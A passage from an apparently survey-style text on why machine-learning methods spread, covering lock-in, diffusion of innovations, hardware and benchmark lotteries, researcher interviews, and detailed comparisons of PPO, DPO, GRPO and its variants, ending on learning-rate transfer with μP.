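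Puffert is less sceptical. He cites an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10 percent less efficient than the alternatives, and he describes a more costly case. British railways used small, outdated coal wagons until the government nationalized the industry after the Second World War, although modern wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. The collieries owned many of the wagons, and the railways would have saved little until most of them had been replaced.

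Machine learning differs from these cases in two ways, one that strengthens lock-in and one that weakens it. Nobody owns the formula for most optimizers, so nobody profits from subsidizing the first users of a better one. But a company can train a model with an unusual optimizer even if nobody else does, whereas a typist needs to find the same keyboard in every office. Lock-in should therefore be weaker for optimizers than for shared software or chips. Consistent with this, AdamW replaced Adam in recipes for large language models despite Adam's long head start.

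### Attributes of innovations and standardized packages

Sociologists have paid more attention to how a new method looks to the people deciding whether to use it. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), Everett Rogers drew together studies of farmers, doctors and other adopters. Later editions list five attributes that affect how fast an innovation spreads. Their effect depends on how potential users perceive them, which may differ from what a careful test would find.

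| Attribute | Meaning | Example from machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | How much better the innovation seems than what it replaces | AdamW cut test error on image tasks by 15 percent |
| Compatibility | How well it fits users' existing habits and needs | RMSNorm can replace layer normalization without other changes |
| Complexity | How hard it seems to understand and use | AdEMAMix has seven hyperparameters to search |
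| Trialability | How easily people can try it on a small scale | Adam often works in a single run at its defaults |
| Observability | How easily other people can see the results | AMSGrad's better guarantee did not show up in test scores |

Complexity slows adoption, and the other four attributes speed it up. The list fits AMSGrad's failure to replace Adam, since AMSGrad mainly lacked a visible advantage. The list is less useful for separating convenience from performance. Compatibility, complexity and trialability all concern convenience, and Rogers also counted convenience as a form of relative advantage.

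Joan Fujimura studied cancer laboratories in the 1980s, when many biologists took up the theory that certain normal genes can mutate and cause cancer. The theory came with standard techniques for cutting and copying DNA. Laboratories could learn these techniques fairly quickly and buy some of the materials ready-made. Fujimura called a theory combined with standard techniques a "standardized package". This one spread because it gave scientists "doable" problems. A problem is doable if the experiment works, the laboratory has the staff and equipment for it, and funders and journals want the result.

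On this account, methods spread together with the code and conventions that support them, so ease of tuning is only part of ease of use. A student who trains a network with Adam also gets library code, published settings to copy and reviewers who will not question the choice. A competing optimizer that is equally easy to tune has none of these at first.

### The hardware and software lotteries

Sara Hooker, then at Google, brought the question to machine learning in her essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). The title refers to cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

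Her main example is the long wait for deep neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow at multiplying large matrices. Graphics chips, originally made for games and film, can do many simple calculations at once, and in the 2000s researchers began to train networks on them. In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another paper reported doing the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

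Support vector machines lost to neural networks because the networks performed much better, but that advantage depended on cheap graphics chips. The best performance a method can reach with tuning can therefore change with the hardware, even if the method stays the same. The delay in adopting deep learning may also have had other causes. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, attribute the neglect of deep learning partly to gatekeeping against unpopular research. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

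Software can favour some ideas in the same way. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers mostly used the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suited systems built from logical rules. Both languages were awkward for neural networks, so neural network researchers had to write more of their own code in lower-level languages. Hooker's more recent example is the capsule network, which is meant to recognize objects from different angles. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for matrix multiplication.

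Hardware explains much less about choices between methods that need similar computation. SGD, Adam and AMSGrad all run well on graphics chips, so hardware gave none of them an advantage. Some developers have even picked the option less convenient for their hardware, such as the form of query-key normalization that requires chips to exchange data. Hardware seems to determine which broad families of methods are practical, while the choice within a family seems to depend on something else.

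### The benchmark lottery

A method's reputation also depends on which tests the field happens to use. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) called this *The Benchmark Lottery*. They took the SuperGLUE scores of about 55 language models, many of them Transformers that differed in details such as normalization. They asked which model would have come first if SuperGLUE had included only some of its eight language tasks.

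The 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks produced six different winners. The rankings of the top three or top five models were even less stable, with almost 60 different orders among the 70 combinations. The choice of tasks therefore had a large influence on which good model came first, but most of the 55 models would not have won with any combination.

Dehghani and colleagues argue that once a method becomes fashionable, researchers tune it more and find better configurations, which improves its results further. This is Arthur's feedback applied to measured performance, so a large lead on a benchmark may partly reflect earlier popularity. Dehghani and colleagues also mention that researchers sometimes abandon benchmarks that are tedious to use, so convenience can influence which methods win by affecting which benchmarks stay in use.

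The choice of tasks also affects which optimizer looks better. SGD would have looked better than Adam if the field had tested only on CIFAR-10, but worse if it had tested only on film reviews.

### Switching costs

In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) apply the economists' idea of path dependence to the spread of Transformers from language to images and other data. They argue that researchers who leave the dominant approach lose its software, their intuition for making it work, and the likely rewards of working on a popular topic. Each additional year spent on the dominant approach makes staying with it easier relative to leaving.

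They give two examples in which the newer method's central idea contributed less to its success than it seemed. In metric learning, which trains networks to judge how similar two items are, a decade of reported advances mostly disappeared when researchers adjusted for increased computing. In image recognition, Transformers overtook convolutional networks, but the older networks became competitive on large datasets once researchers added some of the Transformers' design improvements.

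Neurons in the brain send brief spikes when their inputs change. Fishman and Hancox-Li report that artificial versions, called spiking networks, never caught on, largely because they are hard to run on standard hardware. Biological neurons also transform each input before adding the inputs together, whereas artificial neurons add first. Copying this would often take a single line of code, yet few people have done so. Hardware and convenience can't explain why such an easy change is rare, and the simplest explanation is that researchers saw no gain in performance.

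Fishman and Hancox-Li conclude that the only way to find out whether a neglected approach is better is to invest as much in it as in the dominant one. This standard is reasonable but demanding. It also means that an alternative's lack of good results is weak evidence against it if few people have tried it.

### Interviews with language researchers

The best direct evidence about why researchers choose their methods comes from Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. Between November 2022 and May 2023, they interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. About 69 percent worked at universities and the rest in industry. The interviews lasted 58 minutes on average and covered how the field had changed during each person's career. The team then labelled recurring themes in the transcripts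 and checked the changes people described against publication data.

Several interviewees said that software had influenced their choice of methods. One recalled spending about 90 percent of the time reimplementing other people's papers. As more authors released code for the same few libraries, trying their methods took much less work. One interviewee said that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". Another had seen the time new students needed to get started fall from six months to a few weeks.

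Some answers sound more like imitation. One researcher said, "Everybody uses PyTorch, so now I use PyTorch too". But copying a popular choice can also be convenient, because it comes with more code and more people to ask for help. Python is a clearer case. Several mid-career researchers strongly disliked the language, and one called it an impediment to getting work done, but even the fiercest critics used it for most of their research because other languages lacked good NLP tools or a large enough community. This is close to Arthur's model, in which people give up their own preference once enough others have chosen differently.

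Research also concentrated on individual models. In 2021, 46.7 percent of papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research, cited BERT, a language model that Google had released for others to adapt. Only two other papers had ever passed 20 percent in a single year: the paper that introduced the Transformer, with 27 percent in 2021, and GloVe, a set of word representations, with 21 percent in 2019. Not everyone who cites BERT uses it, so these figures measure attention better than adoption.

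BERT was easy to download and adapt and also performed very well, so its popularity doesn't show which mattered more. The interviews have a similar limit, because people don't always know why they made a choice. The sample was mostly Western, and everyone in it had at least three publications in the field, so it left out people who struggled with the standard tools and gave up. The interviews are good evidence that ease of implementation matters to working researchers, but not that it has caused a worse method to become standard.

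Some interviewees defended benchmarks, arguing that measuring performance had helped the field move on from methods that people liked for their elegance but that did poorly in tests. They thought less principled methods often won because they worked better.

### Ease of use as part of merit

A more basic objection is that convenience is part of a method's merit. Hooker quotes the computer pioneer John Mauchly, who thought that a coding system should be judged largely by "how easy it is for the operator to obtain results". Similarly, a method's best tuned performance is useless if nobody has the resources to find the settings that produce it. Liebowitz and Margolis make a similar point about standards: switching costs are real, so staying with a slightly worse technology can be the efficient choice.

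The invented methods A and B from the discussion of tuning budgets show the force of this objection. A's expected best score after n runs was 90 − 20 × 0.9ⁿ, and B's was 86 − 6 × 0.4ⁿ. Now suppose each run has a cost, measured in points of score, and a researcher plans the number of runs that gives the best result after subtracting it:

| Cost of one run | Best number of runs, A | Net score, A | Best number of runs, B | Net score, B |
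|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 29 | 86.2 | 4 | 85.4 |
| 0.2 points | 22 | 83.6 | 4 | 85.0 |

A is the better method at the lower penalty per run. At the higher penalty, 0.2 points per run, a researcher does better to pick B, because the penalty for finding A's higher peak exceeds the peak's advantage over B.

This is right as advice to an individual user, but as an explanation of what a whole field uses, it leaves out where the convenience came from. Some of it comes from the method itself, as when Adam cancels the scale of the gradients. The rest, including tested defaults, library code and experienced colleagues, builds up through use, and a rival method could have had it too. As in Arthur's second example, the field can miss a method that would have been better for everyone after a few years of the same attention, even if every user sensibly picks the one that is easiest today.

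Defining merit to include everything that makes people choose a method also makes it true by definition that the method with the most merit wins. That claim can be tested if merit means a method's best performance after tuning, and the effort needed to reach that performance is considered separately.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A popular method is usually convenient, accurate, well suited to the hardware and widely copied. To separate the effects of these traits on its popularity, we need cases in which only one of them changes.

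| Change | If convenience decides | If tuned performance decides | If hardware decides | If imitation decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A method becomes easier to tune, with the same peak and the same computation | It spreads | No effect | No effect | No effect until prominent users adopt it |
| Trials become cheaper for everyone | Users move to methods that reward long searches | No effect | No effect | No effect |
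| New chips speed up one kind of method | It spreads if users can run more trials | It spreads if its peak rises | It spreads | No effect until prominent users adopt it |
| A famous laboratory adopts an unusual method | No effect | No effect | No effect | It spreads |

The first case is the most direct test of convenience. It has happened to Muon, which developers adapted to reuse AdamW's settings. But improvements rarely change only one thing, as AdamW and batch normalization showed. A clean test needs measurements of the tuned peak before and after the change, and the date when adoption rose. If people already knew that a method had a high peak but adopted it only after it became easy to use, convenience is the likelier cause.

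Imitation is hard to separate from convenience because a famous laboratory's recipe also contains tested settings, which save work for anyone who copies it. One clue is Adam's β₂, which theory and experiments suggest should be higher with small batches than with large ones. A developer who trains with small batches probably copied the value if it is still the 0.95 from well-known recipes, and probably tuned it if it is higher.

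Software defaults can help distinguish two kinds of convenience, having code ready to run and being able to tune it easily. PyTorch's version of AdamW, for example, is harder to tune than the published algorithm, but easy to correct. If users know about the difference and keep the default anyway, ready-to-run code matters more to them than easy tuning. If they don't know, their choice is weak evidence of which they value more.

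Comparing users with different budgets would also help. If convenience decides, a student and a large company should often choose different methods, because the company can pay for a longer search for good settings. But the company's advantage may be smaller than its budget suggests, because a developer training a model with billions of weights may be able to test only two or three learning rates at full size, fewer than the student can try on a small network.

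## 2017 to 2026: PPO, DPO and GRPO

Hyperparameters are harder to choose in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. Because the model produces its own training data, a bad step can leave it learning from worse examples, whereas in ordinary training the data stays the same. Three algorithms have been competing options for this use in language models, each simpler than the earlier method it could replace: proximal policy optimization (PPO), direct preference optimization (DPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

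### RLHF in three steps

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people prefer, and developers use it both to make models helpful and as a safety method. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train the model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. Then they collect people's choices between pairs of responses and fit a reward model, a network that gives any response a score r. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the difference in score determines how often people prefer one response to another:

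probability that A beats B = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent and a lead of three gives 95 percent.

In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise its average score. The reward model is only reliable for responses like those it was fitted to, and a language model that drifts far enough will find bad responses with high scores. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting. If π(y) is the probability that the model gives response y, and π_ref(y) is the probability under the starting model, training maximizes the average of:

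r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. With β = 0.1, a response that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.23 points.

### From TRPO to PPO

PPO was designed for reinforcement learning in general, before anyone used it on large language models. John Schulman and colleagues introduced its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), in 2015. Both methods use the advantage of an action, which is how much better it turned out than expected, and the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. For a language model, an action is usually one token. TRPO maximizes the average of ratio × advantage while keeping the KL divergence between the old and new models below a small limit, such as 0.01.

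*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) explains the trade-off between limiting the size of each update, as TRPO does, and penalizing large updates. Under certain assumptions, TRPO's limit guarantees that every update improves the model, but enforcing it requires estimates of curvature, which take a lot of computation for large networks. A penalty avoids these estimates, but the user has to choose its strength, which is difficult.

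Schulman and colleagues replaced the limit with a clipped ratio in 2017:

objective = the smaller of ratio × advantage and clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage

The clip function moves any ratio outside the range to the nearest end of it. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10 before the update:

| New probability | Ratio | Objective if the advantage is +1 | Objective if the advantage is −1 |
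|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.2 | −1.5 |

Raising a good token's probability above 0.12 does not increase the objective, and neither does lowering a bad token's probability below 0.08, so the gradient is zero in both cases. If a good token's probability has fallen or a bad token's has risen, the gradient remains and pushes it back.

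Clipping doesn't enforce a limit on the change. A token's probability can keep rising after its own gradient has vanished, because updates for other tokens change the same weights. Lian cites a 2018 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that PPO cannot keep the model within the intended region. They also found that TRPO's guarantee is weaker than it looks, because TRPO limits the average divergence while the theory requires a limit on the largest, which was several orders of magnitude above the bound. Both algorithms still improved their rewards.

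When OpenAI released PPO in July 2017, it said the algorithm had become its default "because of its ease of use and good performance". According to Lian, PPO's performance matches that of TRPO, an older method. This is one of the better examples of convenience deciding which method becomes standard, because PPO was simpler but had weaker theoretical support, and the two performed about the same when tuned. But PPO also needed less computation per step and came from a famous laboratory, which may also explain its adoption.

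### What PPO needs in order to work

PPO is simpler than TRPO, but it is still complicated to run on a language model. It keeps four models in memory:

- the model being trained
- a frozen copy of the starting model, for the drift penalty
- the reward model
- a value model, also under training, which predicts the final reward at each token so that the algorithm can calculate advantages

If all four models have 70 billion weights at two bytes each, the weights take 560 gigabytes, before any gradients or optimizer averages. Training is also slow because the model has to generate new responses throughout.

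PPO's results depend heavily on how people implement it. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, started with a basic version and a batch size of 64 and added three changes one after another. They rescaled the advantages to a standard size, enlarged the batches, and let the reference model slowly follow the trained one. They tested a 7-billion-weight model on dialogue and a 34-billion-weight model on APPS, a set of programming problems. The APPS figures give the share of problems that the model solved within five attempts:

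| Version | Dialogue (reward score) | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| With rescaled advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

The basic version of PPO was almost as good as the final one on dialogue, but it cut the model's success rate on introductory programming problems by more than half. Someone who tested only that version would have concluded that PPO damages models. The gap between a careless and a careful implementation was 26 points, far larger than most differences between algorithms in this field.

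### How DPO removes the reward model

In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford showed that the drift-penalized objective has an exact solution, and that developers can train towards it without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. The derivation is short. Define a new model π* by raising the starting probability of each response according to its reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

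Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

r(y) = β × log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β × log Z

Putting this expression into the objective turns it into:

β × log Z − β × (average of log(π(y) / π*(y)))

The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained. The average in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when they are equal. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*.

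Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, each with a starting probability of one half, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the best model gives the better response 73 percent of the time. This rises to 88 percent with β = 0.5 and to over 99.99 percent with β = 0.1, because a lower β lets the model move further from its starting probabilities for the same reward.

Nobody can calculate Z for a real model, because there are far too many possible responses. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z cancels. If w is the response that people preferred and l is the one they rejected, the negative log-probability of their choice becomes the DPO loss:

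loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − log(π(l) / π_ref(l))])

Training starts at a loss of 0.69, since both ratios are 1. If the preferred response then becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.63 with β = 0.1, or to 0.22 with β = 1.

DPO looks like ordinary training on a fixed dataset. It doesn't sample new responses, and it drops the separate reward model and the value model, so it needs two models in memory instead of four. Apart from the usual learning rate and batch size, its one main setting is β. PPO has at least four such settings: the clipping range, the strength of the drift penalty, the weight of the value model's loss and how far ahead the advantages are calculated.

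### The cost of a fixed dataset

DPO is convenient and its derivation is exact, but the theoretical argument for it holds only with enough data. Xu and colleagues give an example with three responses, to which the starting model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The dataset contains a single comparison, in which the first response beat the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second response has probability zero, however the remaining probability is split between the other two. A model that gives the first response 10 percent of the time and the third 90 percent therefore minimizes the loss, although nobody judged the third response. The drift penalty in PPO would rule this model out, because the starting model never gives the third response.

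The example is extreme, because real language models give every response some probability. But in a small artificial test, Xu and colleagues saw DPO raise a response's probability from 0.11 to 0.23 even though the response was not in the data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) summarizes a theorem that supports the same point. DPO is guaranteed to find the best model only if its data covers the responses of every model it might produce. PPO needs data that covers only the best model's responses, because it tries new responses during training.

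### PPO against DPO in 2024

By 2024 DPO had produced many of the best results on academic benchmarks, but Xu and colleagues wrote that the most successful products, ChatGPT and Claude, were trained with PPO. They compared DPO directly with their improved version of PPO. They also tested iterative DPO, in which the model generates new responses between rounds of training and a reward model or a set of test programs labels them.

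| Test | Before | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses (7 billion weights) | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness, relative to an earlier public model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| CodeContests problems solved (34 billion weights) | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

When GPT-4 judged responses in general dialogue, PPO's won 42 percent of comparisons, DPO's won 30 percent, and the rest were ties. In programming, after DPO the model could no longer write working code. PPO did not always help either, as the smallest model solved 30.0 percent of introductory APPS problems before PPO and 29.4 percent after.

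DPO was sensitive to its data, as PPO was to its code. In the safety experiment, only 55.4 percent of responses were safe after the first attempt at DPO. Training the starting model on safe responses from the same dataset raised this to 71.8 percent. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe, and then pairs in which both were safe, raised it to 95.8 percent. DPO has few numerical settings, but choosing the data still took several attempts.

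Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller gap in a broader comparison, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained a 13-billion-weight model with each algorithm on five datasets and averaged the results over six kinds of skill. The model scored 56.8 before this training.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
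| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points on safety came entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose data made both versions less safe. On the other four datasets, the two were within a point of each other on safety.

The choice of data mattered far more than the choice between DPO and PPO. When Ivison and colleagues trained with DPO on 14 datasets, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. On the best dataset, DPO gained 4.2 points over the starting model, and switching to PPO added another 1.2. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) later compared five datasets using identical DPO training settings. The average score of a Llama model with 8 billion weights ranged from 50.2 to 54.0. The paper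 also checked the labels with an independent reward model, whose rankings matched the recorded preferences in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs for four of the five datasets. A small team that chose DPO and used the time it saved to clean its data could well have ended up with a better model than one that struggled with PPO.

Meta chose DPO for Llama 3 even though it could afford PPO. In its 2024 report on the models, the company wrote that it had also tried PPO, but that DPO needed less computing for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. It gave no scores for the comparison. If convenience alone decided the choice, small laboratories would use DPO and rich ones PPO. The contrast between academic results and ChatGPT fits that pattern, but Meta's choice does not, unless DPO really did perform better or tuning PPO on a very large model was too expensive even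 for Meta.

### Twenty versions of DPO

Researchers soon proposed dozens of changes to the DPO loss. SimPO drops the reference model and divides each log-probability by the length of the response. IPO replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one, and KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (March 2026), Li used the same software to train a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights on 20 versions of DPO, including the original. Li ran each version five times with different random seeds and tested the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

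Plain DPO solved 49.8 percent of the problems on average. Eleven variants had higher averages, led by ORPO with 53.9 percent, but none was significantly better. Eight had lower averages, and only SimPO, with 38.2 percent, was significantly worse. Li compares the result to the finding of Lucic and colleagues that most GAN variants are about equally good after tuning.

With 19 comparisons to plain DPO, some variant is likely to look better by luck, so Li counted a difference as significant only if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 0.26 percent of the time. Each version was run five times, and plain DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points between runs. If a variant's scores vary as much, its average has to be about 6 points higher than plain DPO's to pass, and its true advantage has to be nearly 8 points for an 80 percent chance of passing. Li states that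 the design had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 1 point, but that would take roughly 150 runs of each version. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points failed the test but may well be real.

The five seeds may also not be five independent trials. Twelve of the versions finished with exactly the same loss under every seed, which suggests a software bug kept the data in the same order. Li also ran each variant with its published default settings, so the experiment measured how well the variants work without tuning. The results give someone without the resources for tuning little reason to switch from plain DPO, but they don't show that all the variants would perform equally well at their best settings.

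Li ranks the choices by how much they change the GSM8K score: about 50 points for model size, 10 for the general type of training, 9 for generating new responses during training instead of using a fixed dataset, and 1 for the loss function. Much of the effect of size comes from what the models could do before this training, when the 7-billion-weight model already solved 75.8 percent of the problems and the 1.5-billion-weight model 31.2 percent. The 1 point for the loss function seems low, given that the averages of the 20 versions ranged from 38 to 54 percent. Size also changed how the preference methods ranked. SimPO was the worst at 1.5 billion weights but the best at 7 billion, where it scored 85.8 percent against 83.9 for DPO, so a developer who chose a loss by testing it on the smaller model would have picked the wrong one for the larger model.

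### GRPO

GRPO keeps the sampling of new responses but removes the value model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 for a mathematics model and later used it for DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and the algorithm compares each reward r with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

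In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so GRPO doesn't need a reward model. Suppose four responses to a problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in a correct response gets an advantage of +1, and GRPO then applies PPO's clipped objective. If all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so generating and checking the responses uses computation without teaching the model anything.

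Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes a large weight. The only correct response in a group of four has an advantage of 1.7, compared with 7.9 in a group of 64. This could help the model learn from hard problems, but it also magnifies the effect of a lucky guess.

Lambert gives two reasons for dropping the value model: it saves memory, and nobody has established how best to train one from a language model. But the user then has to choose the group size and generate extra responses. DeepSeek used 64 responses per prompt. Lian tried 2, 4 and 8 on a model with 1.5 billion weights and found that 4 clearly beat 2, while 8 did little better than 4.

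GRPO still needed tuning. DeepSeek had set the strength of the drift penalty at 0.04 for a 7-billion-weight model, but in Lian's experiments this value reduced accuracy considerably, and the best results came at 0.0075 and 0.01. With a very weak penalty, the model drifted towards short answers that sometimes left out the reasoning.

### GRPO against PPO

Lian trained the same small Qwen model with each algorithm on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and then tested each trained model on four other benchmarks. Lian ran DAPO, a modified version of GRPO, without its dynamic sampling feature.

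| Benchmark (score, %) | Before training | PPO | GRPO | DAPO without dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 53.3 |
| MATH | 23.3 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 25.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 35.3 | 36.8 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.8 | 27.1 | 28.2 | 30.0 |

PPO and GRPO differ by half a point on GSM8K, which is too little to tell which is better. The benchmark has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of problems alone. The result is consistent with GRPO performing as well as PPO while using one fewer model.

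Li compared a version of GRPO with DPO. At 1.5 billion weights, the model trained with GRPO scored 58.0 percent on GSM8K and the one trained with DPO scored 49.1, but GRPO used 2.8 GPU-hours per run and DPO used 0.33. On MATH, a harder set of problems that neither model had trained on, they scored 26.6 and 26.5 percent. At half a billion weights, GRPO did slightly worse than DPO on GSM8K and used many times as many GPU-hours. A small model rarely solves a problem, so GRPO often samples a group of responses with no correct one to learn from.

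Convenience alone does not easily explain GRPO's popularity, because an equally simple method already existed. REINFORCE, published in 1992, raises the probability of actions in proportion to how far their reward exceeds a baseline. A version called RLOO uses the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt as the baseline, so rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 give advantages of +2/3, −2/3, −2/3 and +2/3. Lambert shows that RLOO's advantages match GRPO's, apart from a constant factor, if GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation. RLOO needs no value model and has no clipping range to set, although clipping lets GRPO take several steps on each batch of responses. Imitation plausibly contributed to GRPO's popularity, because DeepSeek used GRPO rather than RLOO to train its successful reasoning models.

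### Repairs and their settings

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses. Each token in a correct response of 100 tokens therefore counts ten times as much as one in a correct response of 1,000. Long wrong answers also get a smaller penalty per token than short ones. DAPO, which Qiying Yu and colleagues published in 2025, averages over all tokens in the group, so each has the same weight. It also removes the drift penalty and sets separate lower and upper limits for clipping, so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. Its dynamic sampling replaces groups whose responses are all right or all wrong.

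In one set of experiments, Lian found that dynamic sampling made each step take more than 25 percent longer. It raised the objective that training was maximizing, but the model was more accurate without it. Dropping the feature also made the method simpler.

GSPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, clips the geometric mean of the token ratios over a whole response instead of clipping each token's ratio. Single tokens can have very large ratios, and these make training unstable with long responses and in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. If three tokens have ratios of 2, 1 and 0.5, the mean is 1 and GSPO clips nothing. In GRPO with ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the first token would get no gradient. MiniMax's CISPO limits the weight that a token gets from its ratio, so no token loses its gradient completely.

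These repairs hardly changed the number of settings. The counts below follow the formulas in Lambert and Lian, and leave out the learning rate, the batch size and other settings that all the methods share:

| Method | Settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | clipping range, drift penalty, value-loss weight, look-ahead in the advantages, optional bonus for varied outputs | 5 |
| GRPO | clipping range, drift penalty, group size | 3 |
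| DAPO | lower and upper clipping limits, group size | 3 |
| GSPO | clipping range, group size | 2 |
| CISPO | lower and upper clipping limits, group size | 3 |

Removing the value model reduced the number of settings the most. But that number leaves out choices made in the code, such as how to average the loss or whether to divide by the standard deviation. Lambert notes that popular open-source tools differ widely in these details, so two people who report using GRPO with the same settings may be running different algorithms.

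A fix to GRPO that helps a large model can also fail on a small one. In Li's tests at 1.5 billion weights, ordinary GRPO scored 58.0 percent on GSM8K, GSPO 39.6 percent and CISPO 5.2 percent. Li used a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 for CISPO, and most tokens fell outside it. CISPO's low score may therefore be due to a poorly tuned range.

### Algorithms at the leading laboratories

The public record is clearest for companies that release their models' weights. Meta used DPO for Llama 3, DeepSeek used GRPO, Alibaba developed GSPO for its own large models, and MiniMax developed CISPO for its own. Lambert writes that OpenAI was widely known to have used a variant of PPO for ChatGPT, and many early open projects copied that choice.

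Much less is public about what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use now. According to Lambert, leading research in this area often stays hidden inside large companies. Developers now typically train on demonstrations, then on preferences, and then with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, and a laboratory may use a different algorithm at each stage. The companies with the largest tuning budgets publish the least about their choice of method, though they would be the best test of whether people still choose the easier method when they have the resources to use the harder one.

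## 2020 to 2026: optimizers for large language models

The comparisons so far allowed many trials of each optimizer on the model being trained. Developers of the largest language models can't work this way because they do their biggest run only once. They have to predict its settings from smaller runs, so an optimizer that is easy to tune on a small model is of little use to them if its best settings change unpredictably as the model grows.

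### Predicting the settings of a large run

Maximal update parametrization (μP), which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021, predicts how the learning rate should change with a network's width. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of d inputs. At the start of training the weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and the sum grows only with √d. Changes to the weights don't cancel, because the gradient of each weight is proportional to the input it multiplies. On a similar input, all the changes push the sum the same way, so their total effect grows with d.

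Adam's first step moves every weight by about the learning rate. If the inputs have a size of about 1, the effect on a unit's output is:

| Width | Learning rate | Change in output after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.001 | 0.26 |
| 4,096 | 0.001 | 4.1 |
| 4,096 | 0.0000625 | 0.26 |

μP therefore divides Adam's rate for the hidden layers by the width, and makes the starting weights proportional to 1/√d. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* shows the effect on a small Transformer. Without μP, the best rate on a coarse grid fell from 0.003 at width 256 to 0.0003 at width 1,024. With μP, the same base rate was best at every width.

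The best rate also depends on the number of training tokens, which μP doesn't cover. Many developers fit a formula to small runs instead. Wen et al. used this one for each setting, where N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants:

best value = α × N⁻ᴬ × D⁻ᴮ + β

The researchers fitted a formula for predicting optimizer settings to 12 combinations of model size and data. They then checked it with a full search of AdamW's settings on a model with 1.2 billion weights. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best found in the search.

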